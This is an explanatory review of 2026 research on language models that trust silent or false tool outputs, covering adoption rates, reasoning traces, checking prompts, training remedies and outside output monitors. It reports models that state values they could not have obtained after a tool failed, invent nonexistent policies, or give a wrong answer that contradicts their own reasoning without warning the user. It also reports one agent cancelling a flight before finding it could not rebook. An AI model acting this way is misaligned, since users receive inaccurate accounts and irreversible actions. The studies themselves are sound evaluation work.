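The table shows average adoption rates. The last column includes only questions that the model answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

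| Tool and alteration | Adoption, all questions | Adoption when the model was right unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search, unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search, invented or absurd answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Summary, claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Summary, claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code, small error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code, large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

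Overall, models adopted more than one third of the most plausible errors from every tool. Models differed greatly with the code tool, where Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the small errors and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4%, although both solved about 93% of the problems unaided. With web search, even the most resistant model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, adopted 41.1% of the plausible wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions.

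| Model | Adoption, all questions | Adoption when the model was right unaided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did somewhat better than the average of the 14, but they still adopted about half the wrong answers. The sample is small, so the plausible range for Claude Sonnet 5 in the last column is wide, from about 14% to 55%. Models released since then may do better.

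### How much of this trust is a mistake?

Some of the models' deference was reasonable. When Yang and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about long documents, the models adopted 94.7% of the false claims in reading reports written by a second model. But they had answered only 40% of the questions correctly without the reports, and 99% with accurate ones. A model in that position should nearly always defer, and its high adoption rate mainly shows how much damage a rare error can do.

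The search test was also hard on the models. The researchers edited the right answer out of all the relevant results, so a model that searched again would find more support for the wrong one. Real searches usually return some true claims alongside a false one. Many questions were about facts that change quickly, for which a model should often prefer a search result to its memory.

Other results are harder to excuse. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey who never reached orbit. Models also gave unrelated answers such as "11" in more than one in ten cases. That answer should have cast doubt on the search engine, because no reliable source would name a number as a head of government.

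How the false content reached the model made little difference to search answers but a large difference to arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of the small arithmetic errors when the code tool returned them, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The conditions differed in other ways too, since models with the code tool had instructions to use it.

A model can even defer to a tool about something it can see. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked a model to estimate the chance that a certain object was visible in photographs. Its estimate averaged 99.3% when text from a simulated object detector correctly reported the object, and 14.2% when the text falsely reported that the detector had found nothing. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the second figure to 46.1% and barely affected the first.

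#### Does trust vary with reliability?

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They attached reliability labels to the altered search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 73.7% of the wrong answers when the labelled reliability was 0.95, and 71.5% when it was 0.10. When the labels used the words "High" and "Low" instead of numbers, the rates were 74.9% and 70.3%.

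The models should have reacted far more strongly. By the disagreement formula, a model that is right half the time should think the source is right in 95% of disagreements if r is 0.95, but in only 10% if r is 0.10. The models may have underreacted partly because they didn't believe the labels, or didn't know whether the labels applied to the particular claim.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the effect of stated reliability more precisely, though with hints in the prompt instead of tools. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a hint from a source that was supposedly right with probability r and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. Such a source names a given option with probability r if it is correct and (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. The hint should therefore multiply the odds of the named option by

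3r / (1 − r).

At r = 25%, the multiplier is 1 and the hint provides no information. At 5% it is about 0.16, so the hint should count against the option, and at 95% it is 57. The multiplier should therefore grow about 360-fold from r = 5% to r = 95%, but it grew about fourfold for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5-fold for Gemma 4 E2B.

Both models were also more likely to choose the option named in a hint when the hint's source was described as never right. A hint from "my dog" multiplied the odds of choosing the named option by at least seven on average, and one from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still multiplied them by about 1.5. The models could reject an option when the prompt plainly said it was wrong, so they had no general difficulty with negative information.

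When Guo and colleagues put the hints in a mock retrieved passage, the models still followed them, and a warning not to trust the passage only weakened the effect. These models have around 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of what they are told about a source's reliability. But the results with search labels suggest that the problem isn't limited to very small models.

### The right answer in the reasoning, the wrong one in the reply

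Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning can show whether they detected a problem. Yang and colleagues read it in cases where a model had adopted a plausible search error or a small arithmetic error.

With the code tool, Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of such cases and the correct value in 73.0%, compared with 96.0% and 64.2% for the larger Qwen3-235B. The models had the right answer in their context but reported the wrong one. With web search, they mentioned the right answer less often, in 17.6% and 28.5% of cases. The figures for the GPT and Gemini models are less informative because the researchers could read at most summaries of their reasoning, and often had no summary.

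Across web search and code, only 4.2% of the replies that adopted false content included a warning about the conflict. Muse-Glimmer-30B accounted for most of these warnings, since it gave one in about half of the replies in which it adopted a search error. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

Models often called the tool more times when its output was wrong, especially when the tool ran code, which also suggests that they had noticed something. However, the software altered every output for a given problem by the same factor, so repeating a calculation only seemed to confirm the wrong number. A better check would have been to print a known value, such as 1, and see whether it came back as 1.25.

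In a different setting, Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, saw models adopt wrong answers after checking. The models analysed small tables of data, and the software altered what a tool returned but left the original tables intact. For example, a tool might attribute Store B's revenue of $450,000 to Store A. A model could catch this error by rereading the table, but not by checking whether the amount is plausible.

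Silent errors lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 26 to 39 points, depending on the software that connected it to its tools. On a subset of 34 numerical tasks, with the same connecting software, success rates fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, 38% for Qwen3.6-35B and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another experiment, later calls could also return false values. In 101 of its 1,572 runs, models adopted a wrong answer after checking, and in 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned altered data. The usefulness of a check depends on whether it brings in new and correct evidence.

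### What reduced adoption, and by how much

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies, including three additions to the prompt, which they tested on six models. Telling the model to compare a tool's output with its own knowledge lowered the adoption of plausible search errors from 75.4% to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling it to verify conflicting results with further calls lowered adoption only to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy. With the code tool, the same instruction lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%. Telling the model to inform the user about conflicts had a smaller effect on adoption.

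Labels that attributed the altered search results to a named source had little effect on adoption. The rate was 72.4% for Wikipedia, 72.2% for the news agency Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X.

Further training didn't reliably help either. The researchers trained three open models on synthetic search results, using the following methods:

- **Imitation.** The models learned from successful answers, in one version including answers that had resisted false results. This lowered accuracy with correct results in all three models. Even with the examples of resistance, adoption rose from 68.8% to 78.6% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 71.6% in Gemma 4 31B.
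- **Preferences.** The models learned to prefer an answer that resisted a false result to one that adopted it. This lowered adoption in all three, but by at most 4.7 points.
- **Rewards for correct answers.** The training included both true and false search results. Adoption fell slightly in Qwen3-30B and rose slightly in the other two.

They also tried distillation, in which a model learns from another model's feedback on its own attempts. It increased adoption, but it lowered accuracy when the tool's results were correct.

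Other training might still work better, since the researchers trained only on search questions and on a modest scale.

The last remedy changed a model's internal state. The researchers trained linear predictors to tell from that state, just after the first tool output, whether the output was correct. The predictors were almost perfect in three models, with AUROCs between 0.993 and 1.000. They may have relied partly on surface clues, such as a negative result for a sum of positive numbers, but the state still contained information that could have helped the models reject false outputs.

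The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for false and correct tool outputs, then added a multiple of it to those states while the model wrote its reply. This usually made the models less likely to adopt the tool's output. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B also got more answers right when the tool was wrong, without doing worse when the tool was right. The other two models adopted fewer wrong numbers, but their accuracy didn't improve as much, presumably because they often replaced one wrong answer with another. At the highest strength, all three models did worse when the tool was right.

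### Explicit and silent errors during longer tasks

Kraishan tested whether models notice an error in the middle of a longer task. The 24 tasks included booking travel, managing files and trading shares. Six models attempted each task with working tools and with four kinds of fault, in 1,920 trials. Another model then read what each model wrote after the faulty call and judged whether it had treated the result as a problem.

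| Condition | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Silent error | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

The three explicit errors averaged 91.3%. Models noticed them equally often even though they called for different responses, which supports Kraishan's view that models respond to the error message more than to the content.

Correcting for the 26.8% baseline widens the gap between silent and explicit errors. If models would have reported a problem in about a quarter of cases anyway, some apparent detections were coincidences. Assuming these false alarms occur independently of real detection, the real detection rate is (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), or about 44%, for silent errors and about 88% for explicit ones.

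#### Does more reasoning help?

Three of Kraishan's six models were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before acting, and each had a non-reasoning counterpart from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They were no better than their counterparts at completing the task as they would have without the fault.

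Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer of the small arithmetic errors than the ordinary versions did. With 235 billion parameters, the reasoning version adopted 19.2% of the errors and the ordinary version 37.9%. With 30 billion, the rates were 39.4% and 52.2%.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues checked the final answer. Kraishan relied on what the model wrote after the call, so a model that detected a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Reasoning models may express more of their doubts in text that the judge didn't see.

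#### Does a warning help?

For one pair of Claude models, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after each call whether the result was as expected. The instruction had no clear effect. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary model and 2.5 points in the reasoning model, both within the range of chance, and detection of silent errors fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

This contrasts with the large gain from the disclaimer in *Tools Fail*. Kraishan suggests that judging a single output on request is easier than spotting an anomaly while carrying out a plan. The instruction also didn't say that the tools might be wrong, as the disclaimer did. Kraishan tried only one instruction on two models, so other wording might still work. The main findings are also limited because they come from six models and 24 simulated tasks, and the judge agreed with a human reader on only 86% of a sample.

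In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) got better results from a more detailed warning. Their test, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that each take at least five tool calls. The errors are either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. A negative stock count for a shop is an example of a silent error. A temporary error affects only the first call to a tool, so trying again works. After a permanent error, the model has to find another tool or, if there is none, stop.

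The following table shows how often nine models recovered on average, when the prompt warned them about tool failures and outlined ways to respond.

| | Explicit error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Recovery was on average about 37 points lower for silent errors than for explicit ones. The gap was much larger for temporary errors, which are easy to fix once a model detects them. Recovery from permanent errors was already poor when they were explicit, so it could not drop as far when they were silent.

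Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked. When one of the tools made a temporary silent error, the model completed about 6% without the warning and 28% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% with working tools, and the same kind of error reduced this to 7% without the warning and 43% with it.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery. The exact ratio isn't reliable because the models were few and came from different developers, but the pattern suggests that larger models won't automatically be much better at handling faulty tools.

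A larger test, *ToolRobustBench* (2026), points to the same weakness. It introduced faults at different stages of a tool call in 15,456 cases, and performance fell especially sharply when the fault was in the tool output.

#### Trust and distrust together

The false alarms in Kraishan's trials show why a test should also include tools that work. A model that rejected every output would never adopt an error, but it would gain nothing from tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The model should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The reasons to stop include failed tools, conflicting evidence, and ambiguous or risky requests.

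A model had to handle both tasks correctly to score on a pair, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Scores were largely independent of how good a model was at completing tasks. Some models also stopped too late. One cancelled a flight before it found that it couldn't book the replacement.

### Inventing a result after an explicit error

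A model may notice a tool's error and still answer dishonestly. In 1,024 test cases modelled on companies' internal systems, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026, *Fabrication After Tool Failure*) made models call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of the replies, the model either stated a value it couldn't have got from the tool or made up a reason for not answering, such as a nonexistent policy. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed. With the standard prompt from one of them, CrewAI, the rate was 24.7%.

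*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar problem. In 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, the model confidently made something up. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Models usually went wrong the first time they read the faulty data, before they had retried or lost track of the task.

In Sethi and Kenzhebayev's test, the rate of false replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the prompt required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. This requirement gives the model an acceptable way to report a failure, but it depends on the model recognising the failure. A silent error looks like a success, so the model could truthfully report that the retrieval had worked and then pass on the wrong value.

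## Can a model be made to check what a tool returns?

A silent error looks like a normal result, so a model can detect one only by comparing the tool's output with something else, such as a rough estimate, a second tool or the original data. The best comparison depends on the tool, and some checks take as much work as doing the job without the tool.

### Checking a calculator

Sun and colleagues used a broken calculator that could return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5 instead of 25. A different simple check catches each error.

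A positive whole number leaves the same remainder when divided by 9 as the sum of its digits. One can check a calculation by replacing each number with its remainder, redoing the calculation, and comparing the remainders of the two answers. For 120 × 131, the remainders are 3 and 5, and their product, 15, leaves 6. The correct answer, 15,720, also leaves 6, because its digits add up to 15. For (2 + 3) × 5, the remainder should be 7. An answer of 21 fails the check because its digits add up to 3, but 205, which is also wrong, passes because its digits add up to 7.

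A size check rules out 205, because 2 + 3 is less than 10, so five times the sum is less than 50. The answer must also be positive, which rules out −25.

| Output | Digit sum (should be 7) | Size (should be below 50) | Sign (should be positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| 205 | Passes | Caught | Passes |
| −25 | Passes | Passes | Caught |

(The true remainder of −25 is 2, so a program that handles negative numbers properly would catch it, but simply adding the digits ignores the sign.)

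Some errors pass all three checks. If a calculator returns 428 for a bill of 482 dollars, the digits have the same sum, the size is plausible and the sign is right. Dividing by 11 catches this error, because 482 leaves a remainder of 9 and 428 leaves a remainder of 10. A random wrong number has a 1 in 9 chance of passing the check with 9, and about a 1 in 99 chance of passing the checks with both 9 and 11.

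Rounded results need a looser check than exact ones, because multiplying back may not give the original number exactly. If a calculator returns 0.29 for 400 / 1,400, the model can multiply 0.29 by 1,400, and it should accept any product between 393 and 407.

For (2 + 3) × 5, these checks take more work than the calculation itself, but they become worthwhile as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit products, while the digit-sum check adds up about 4n digits. For two-digit numbers that is 4 products against 8 digits, so the check saves no work, but for 30-digit numbers it is 900 products against 120 digits. Using a second calculator is easier still, provided it runs a different program and doesn't share the first one's bugs. Neither method checks whether the model wrote the right expression.

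### Checking a translation or a search result

A model can check a translation by having the translator turn it back into the original language. If "No es viejo" ("It is not old") came back as "Es viejo", the model could detect that the "not" had disappeared. But this check often misses ambiguity. The Spanish word "banco" can mean "bench" or "bank", so if the translator turns Marta's old bench into an old bank, translating the error back can produce exactly the original Spanish sentence. The check can also wrongly flag a good translation that comes back in different words.

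Translating back is most useful when the model reads the original language well and the target language badly. If the tool translates a sentence from English into Quechua and back, the model only has to compare two English sentences. A model that reads both languages well can judge the translation directly, but it could probably have translated the sentence without the tool.

The best check on a search result is a second source that didn't take its information from the first. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If one copies the other, both will be wrong 10% of the time. Ten old pages on PayPal's website that name Alex Chriss as CEO are no better than one, because they are all out of date for the same reason. A second search takes about as much work as the first, and it is wasted if the model could have answered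 reliably from memory.

### Mandatory and optional checks

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested whether models make such checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 were given the same 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic. In half the trials, hidden software was set to replace one tool output with a plausible wrong one. For example, a tool that should have returned 16 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3 returned 88/5.

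The researchers compared four policies. The first gave the models no instruction to check anything. Under the mandatory policy, the software prompted the model after its first answer to check its reasoning, its use of tools and the answer, and then to submit again. The other two policies gave the model a verifier but made its use optional. One verifier was a fresh copy of the model that was given only the problem and the disputed result. The other was a tool that used a different method, such as substituting the solutions back into an equation.

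The table shows the share of correct final answers, along with false distrust, which here means flagging a correct tool output as wrong.

| Policy | Haiku, corrupted tool | Sonnet, corrupted tool | Haiku, working tool | Sonnet, working tool | False distrust (each model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% | Not measured |
| Mandatory check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |
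| Optional fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Optional other method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 100% | 0% |

With the mandatory check, neither model gave a wrong answer. Without it, Haiku made 8 errors in 29 trials and Sonnet made 5 in 27, so chance is unlikely to explain Haiku's improvement but could explain Sonnet's. Each model wrongly distrusted a correct tool result in one of 31 trials, but this didn't lead to a wrong final answer.

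The optional verifiers helped little, mainly because the models seldom used them. The models consulted the fresh copy in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the other method in 19 of 55. Their final answers were correct in 25 of these 26 trials, though they may have consulted a verifier mostly when the error was already obvious.

The models also checked results in other ways, such as by repeating a calculation. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi split the overall success rate accordingly:

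P(correct) = P(check) · P(correct | check) + P(no check) · P(correct | no check).

With the optional fresh copy, the models made some kind of check in 68.5% of the corrupted trials and were always right when they did. They were right in 35.3% of the trials without a check, so their overall accuracy was about 80% (0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353). Forcing a check in the unchecked trials might not have fixed the errors, because those trials may have been harder.

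The mandatory policy's perfect score is also partly due to the set-up. The software corrupted at most one call per trial, so a model that repeated the call received the true value. The models did this in 11 of the 55 mandatory-check trials. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without a tool, and tools matter least for such problems.

### Would a plain second attempt do as well?

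A model that checks its work also gets another chance at the problem. To separate the effect of checking from that of a second attempt, Tao and Yin included a plain retry in their tests of corrupted data tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 118 questions about small tables, and the software altered only the first suitable tool output. In the retry, the model started again without seeing its first answer, and the second answer counted. In the two checking methods, the model received its first answer as an untrusted claim to verify. One of these methods added a checklist of items such as units, filters, column meanings and which name belongs to which number.

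| Method | Correct with corrupted tools | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain retry | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Instruction to verify | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Instruction to verify, with checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

There is no sign that the checklist added anything to a second attempt, although without the retry for comparison it would have seemed to raise accuracy by 8 points. However, the retry's lead over the verification instruction may not be real. When people rescored the answers to 20 tasks, the instruction's score rose from 80% to 100%, level with the retry, because the scoring program had marked several correct answers wrong.

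The retry may have succeeded because the second attempt could read correct data. Tao and Yin tested the effect of the available evidence in a separate experiment, with 24 questions about public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. They first gave the model corrupted evidence, then had it either start again or review its earlier work, twice per question. With correct evidence in the second stage, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When the software had corrupted every copy of the relevant value, all 96 answers were wrong. The evidence decided the outcome in this experiment, but that doesn't prove it also explains why the retry succeeded with the 118 questions.

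Tao and Yin distinguish three kinds of independence: a check can avoid copying the suspect output, run a new calculation, or use a different source. Their tasks allowed only the first two, since every check went back to the same tables. In one task, rereading the rows was enough to correct a number that the tool had attached to the wrong group. But if a table had been wrong, recalculating would not have revealed the error.

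### Leaving the check to other software

Software outside the model can check every tool output, whether or not the model detects a problem. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from runs in which the tools worked. For example, it might learn that a price is always positive, or that a result always repeats the order number in the call. If an output breaks a rule, the program leaves the output unchanged but adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the model could use, and the model decides what to do next.

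In a separate audit, the program flagged 79.6% of silent errors and 1.39% of correct outputs. On 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a test by Zhu and colleagues, it raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the list of other tools from the note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Having a way to continue apparently helped the models more than a detailed diagnosis did.

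The program is much weaker at catching errors in text. Of the errors modelled on real incidents, it caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured values, such as a number or a category, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. It would probably suit a calculator or a database better than a translator or a search engine. It also did some harm when the tools worked. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, five tasks succeeded only without the program, though another five succeeded only with it.

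It added 7% to the cost of the model calls, while a second model acting as a reviewer added 498% and helped less. But the reviewer examined calls before they ran, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model could review the results.

### Does training on explicit errors help with silent ones?

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained models to recover when tools fail. They inserted errors into records of tool use and had GPT-5 write a suitable recovery for each, which produced more than 50,000 examples. About 80% contained a failure and the rest were ordinary successes. Training put extra weight on the recovery steps:

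total loss = loss on the whole example + λ · loss on the recovery steps,

where λ sets the extra weight. The model learned, for instance, to wait and retry after a timeout, but to stop and report the problem if a tool rejected its password.

When a call by the trained model failed, the system also searched a bank of more than 55 examples for the most similar failure and retrieved its recovery. With both training and retrieval, Gemma 3 12B recovered from 89.86% of failures (89.68% in the main results table), compared with 23.75% for the untrained model. Without the example bank, the rate was 61.4%, so training accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results, so it is unclear how well the method works with real tools.

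These gains probably don't carry over fully to silent errors. Nearly all the failures that Vuddanti and colleagues list are explicit, such as timeouts, rejected passwords and unreadable replies. The system can match an explicit error message against the example bank, but it has nothing to match when a calculator returns 37 instead of 35. The researchers mention silent failures among those their simulator could insert, but report no separate score for them.

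*PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests models on long tasks with large collections of tools. After an explicit error, models never passed the error message on as an input to a later call, but after a silent error they reused the wrong value in 42.2% of cases.

Part of the skill of recovering from reported errors might transfer to silent ones. Once a model knows that an output is wrong, it can retry, switch tools or stop, whether or not there was an error message. PALADIN trains these recovery steps, but silent errors also require the model to detect the problem. Training directly on false search results hasn't solved detection either. Yang and colleagues' largest reduction in the adoption of false results through such training came with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy on correct results.

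### Why did checking prompts help in some studies and not in others?

A disclaimer made GPT-3.5 much more accurate with the broken calculator, but Kraishan found no clear benefit from an instruction to check each result. Task length is one likely reason, as Kraishan suggests. Kraishan's tasks typically required about seven tool calls, and the model had to keep following the instruction while it booked a trip or moved files.

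The mandatory check in *When Tools Lie* suggests that timing also matters. The check came in a separate message after the model had submitted an answer, when checking was the only thing left to do, and the model couldn't finish without responding. A standing instruction given at the start of a conversation is easier to neglect.

Kraishan's instruction was also worded differently from the disclaimer. It asked only whether each result was what the model expected, and a model often has no expectation about, say, a list of files. But an explicit warning isn't always necessary, since the prompt for the mandatory check didn't say that a tool might be faulty.

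The kind of corruption probably matters just as much. A model that receives 21 for (2 + 3) × 5 can calculate the answer itself. But if a tool leaves one file out of a list, the shorter list looks normal, and the model needs another call or something from earlier in the conversation to notice the gap. In Kraishan's tests, another call would have returned the right data. Yang and colleagues also altered the results of later calls, which may be why their instruction to verify conflicting results helped only modestly.

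Sun's and Yang's teams each compared several wordings on the same tasks, but none of these studies tried the same prompt on both short and long tasks. The studies also used different models and measures. Sun's team counted correct answers, while Kraishan counted how often the model treated the output as a problem. A direct test would put the same disclaimer into short and long tasks with the same errors.

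Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a better outcome. In Kraishan's trials, models tended to recover better from faults they noticed than from faults of the same kind they missed, but the link became weak once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. Across all faults, models reached the same end state as in a run without faults 55.6% of the time when they had noticed the problem and 55.7% when they hadn't. These overall rates are misleading by themselves, because silent errors were the hardest to notice and among the least likely to change the end state.

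### Adoption, false distrust and cost

A check that makes a model reject more wrong outputs may also make it reject more correct ones. Let q be the share of tool outputs that are wrong. Let g be the increase in the chance of a correct final answer when the output is wrong, and h the decrease when it is right. If c is the cost of the check divided by the value of a correct answer, the check is worthwhile when

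q · g − (1 − q) · h > c.

Yang and colleagues' instruction to compare search results with the model's own knowledge reduced adoption of wrong results by 7.8 points and accuracy with correct results by 3.3 points. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer and the check took no extra computation, the instruction would be worthwhile only if more than 0.033 / (0.078 + 0.033), or about 30%, of the search results were wrong. The threshold is similar for document summaries, where adoption fell from 39.0% to 29.3% and accuracy with correct summaries fell from 68.1% to 63.7%. With arithmetic, the same instruction reduced adoption by 9 points without reducing accuracy.

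If a tool is reliable, a check can lose its benefit when it makes the model reject even a few correct outputs. The mandatory check in *When Tools Lie* raised Haiku's accuracy by 27.6 points when the tool was wrong. If the tool were wrong in 1% of cases, the average gain would be less than 0.3 points, and an equally small loss of accuracy in the other cases would cancel it. An experiment with 31 problems can't detect a loss that small. Even without any such loss, if a check costs 1 cent and a correct answer is worth a dollar, the tool would have to be wrong at least 3.6% of the time for the check to cover its cost.

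The program that Panthi and Abdelfattah built has the same problem. If 1% of outputs are wrong, it will flag about 0.8% of all outputs correctly and 1.4% by mistake, so only about 37% of its flags will be right. If 10% are wrong, the figure rises to 86%. If the tool is fairly reliable, a model shouldn't discard an output just because the program flagged it. It could instead run a second check that takes more compute on the flagged outputs only. At a 1% error rate, that would mean about one extra call for every 46 outputs.
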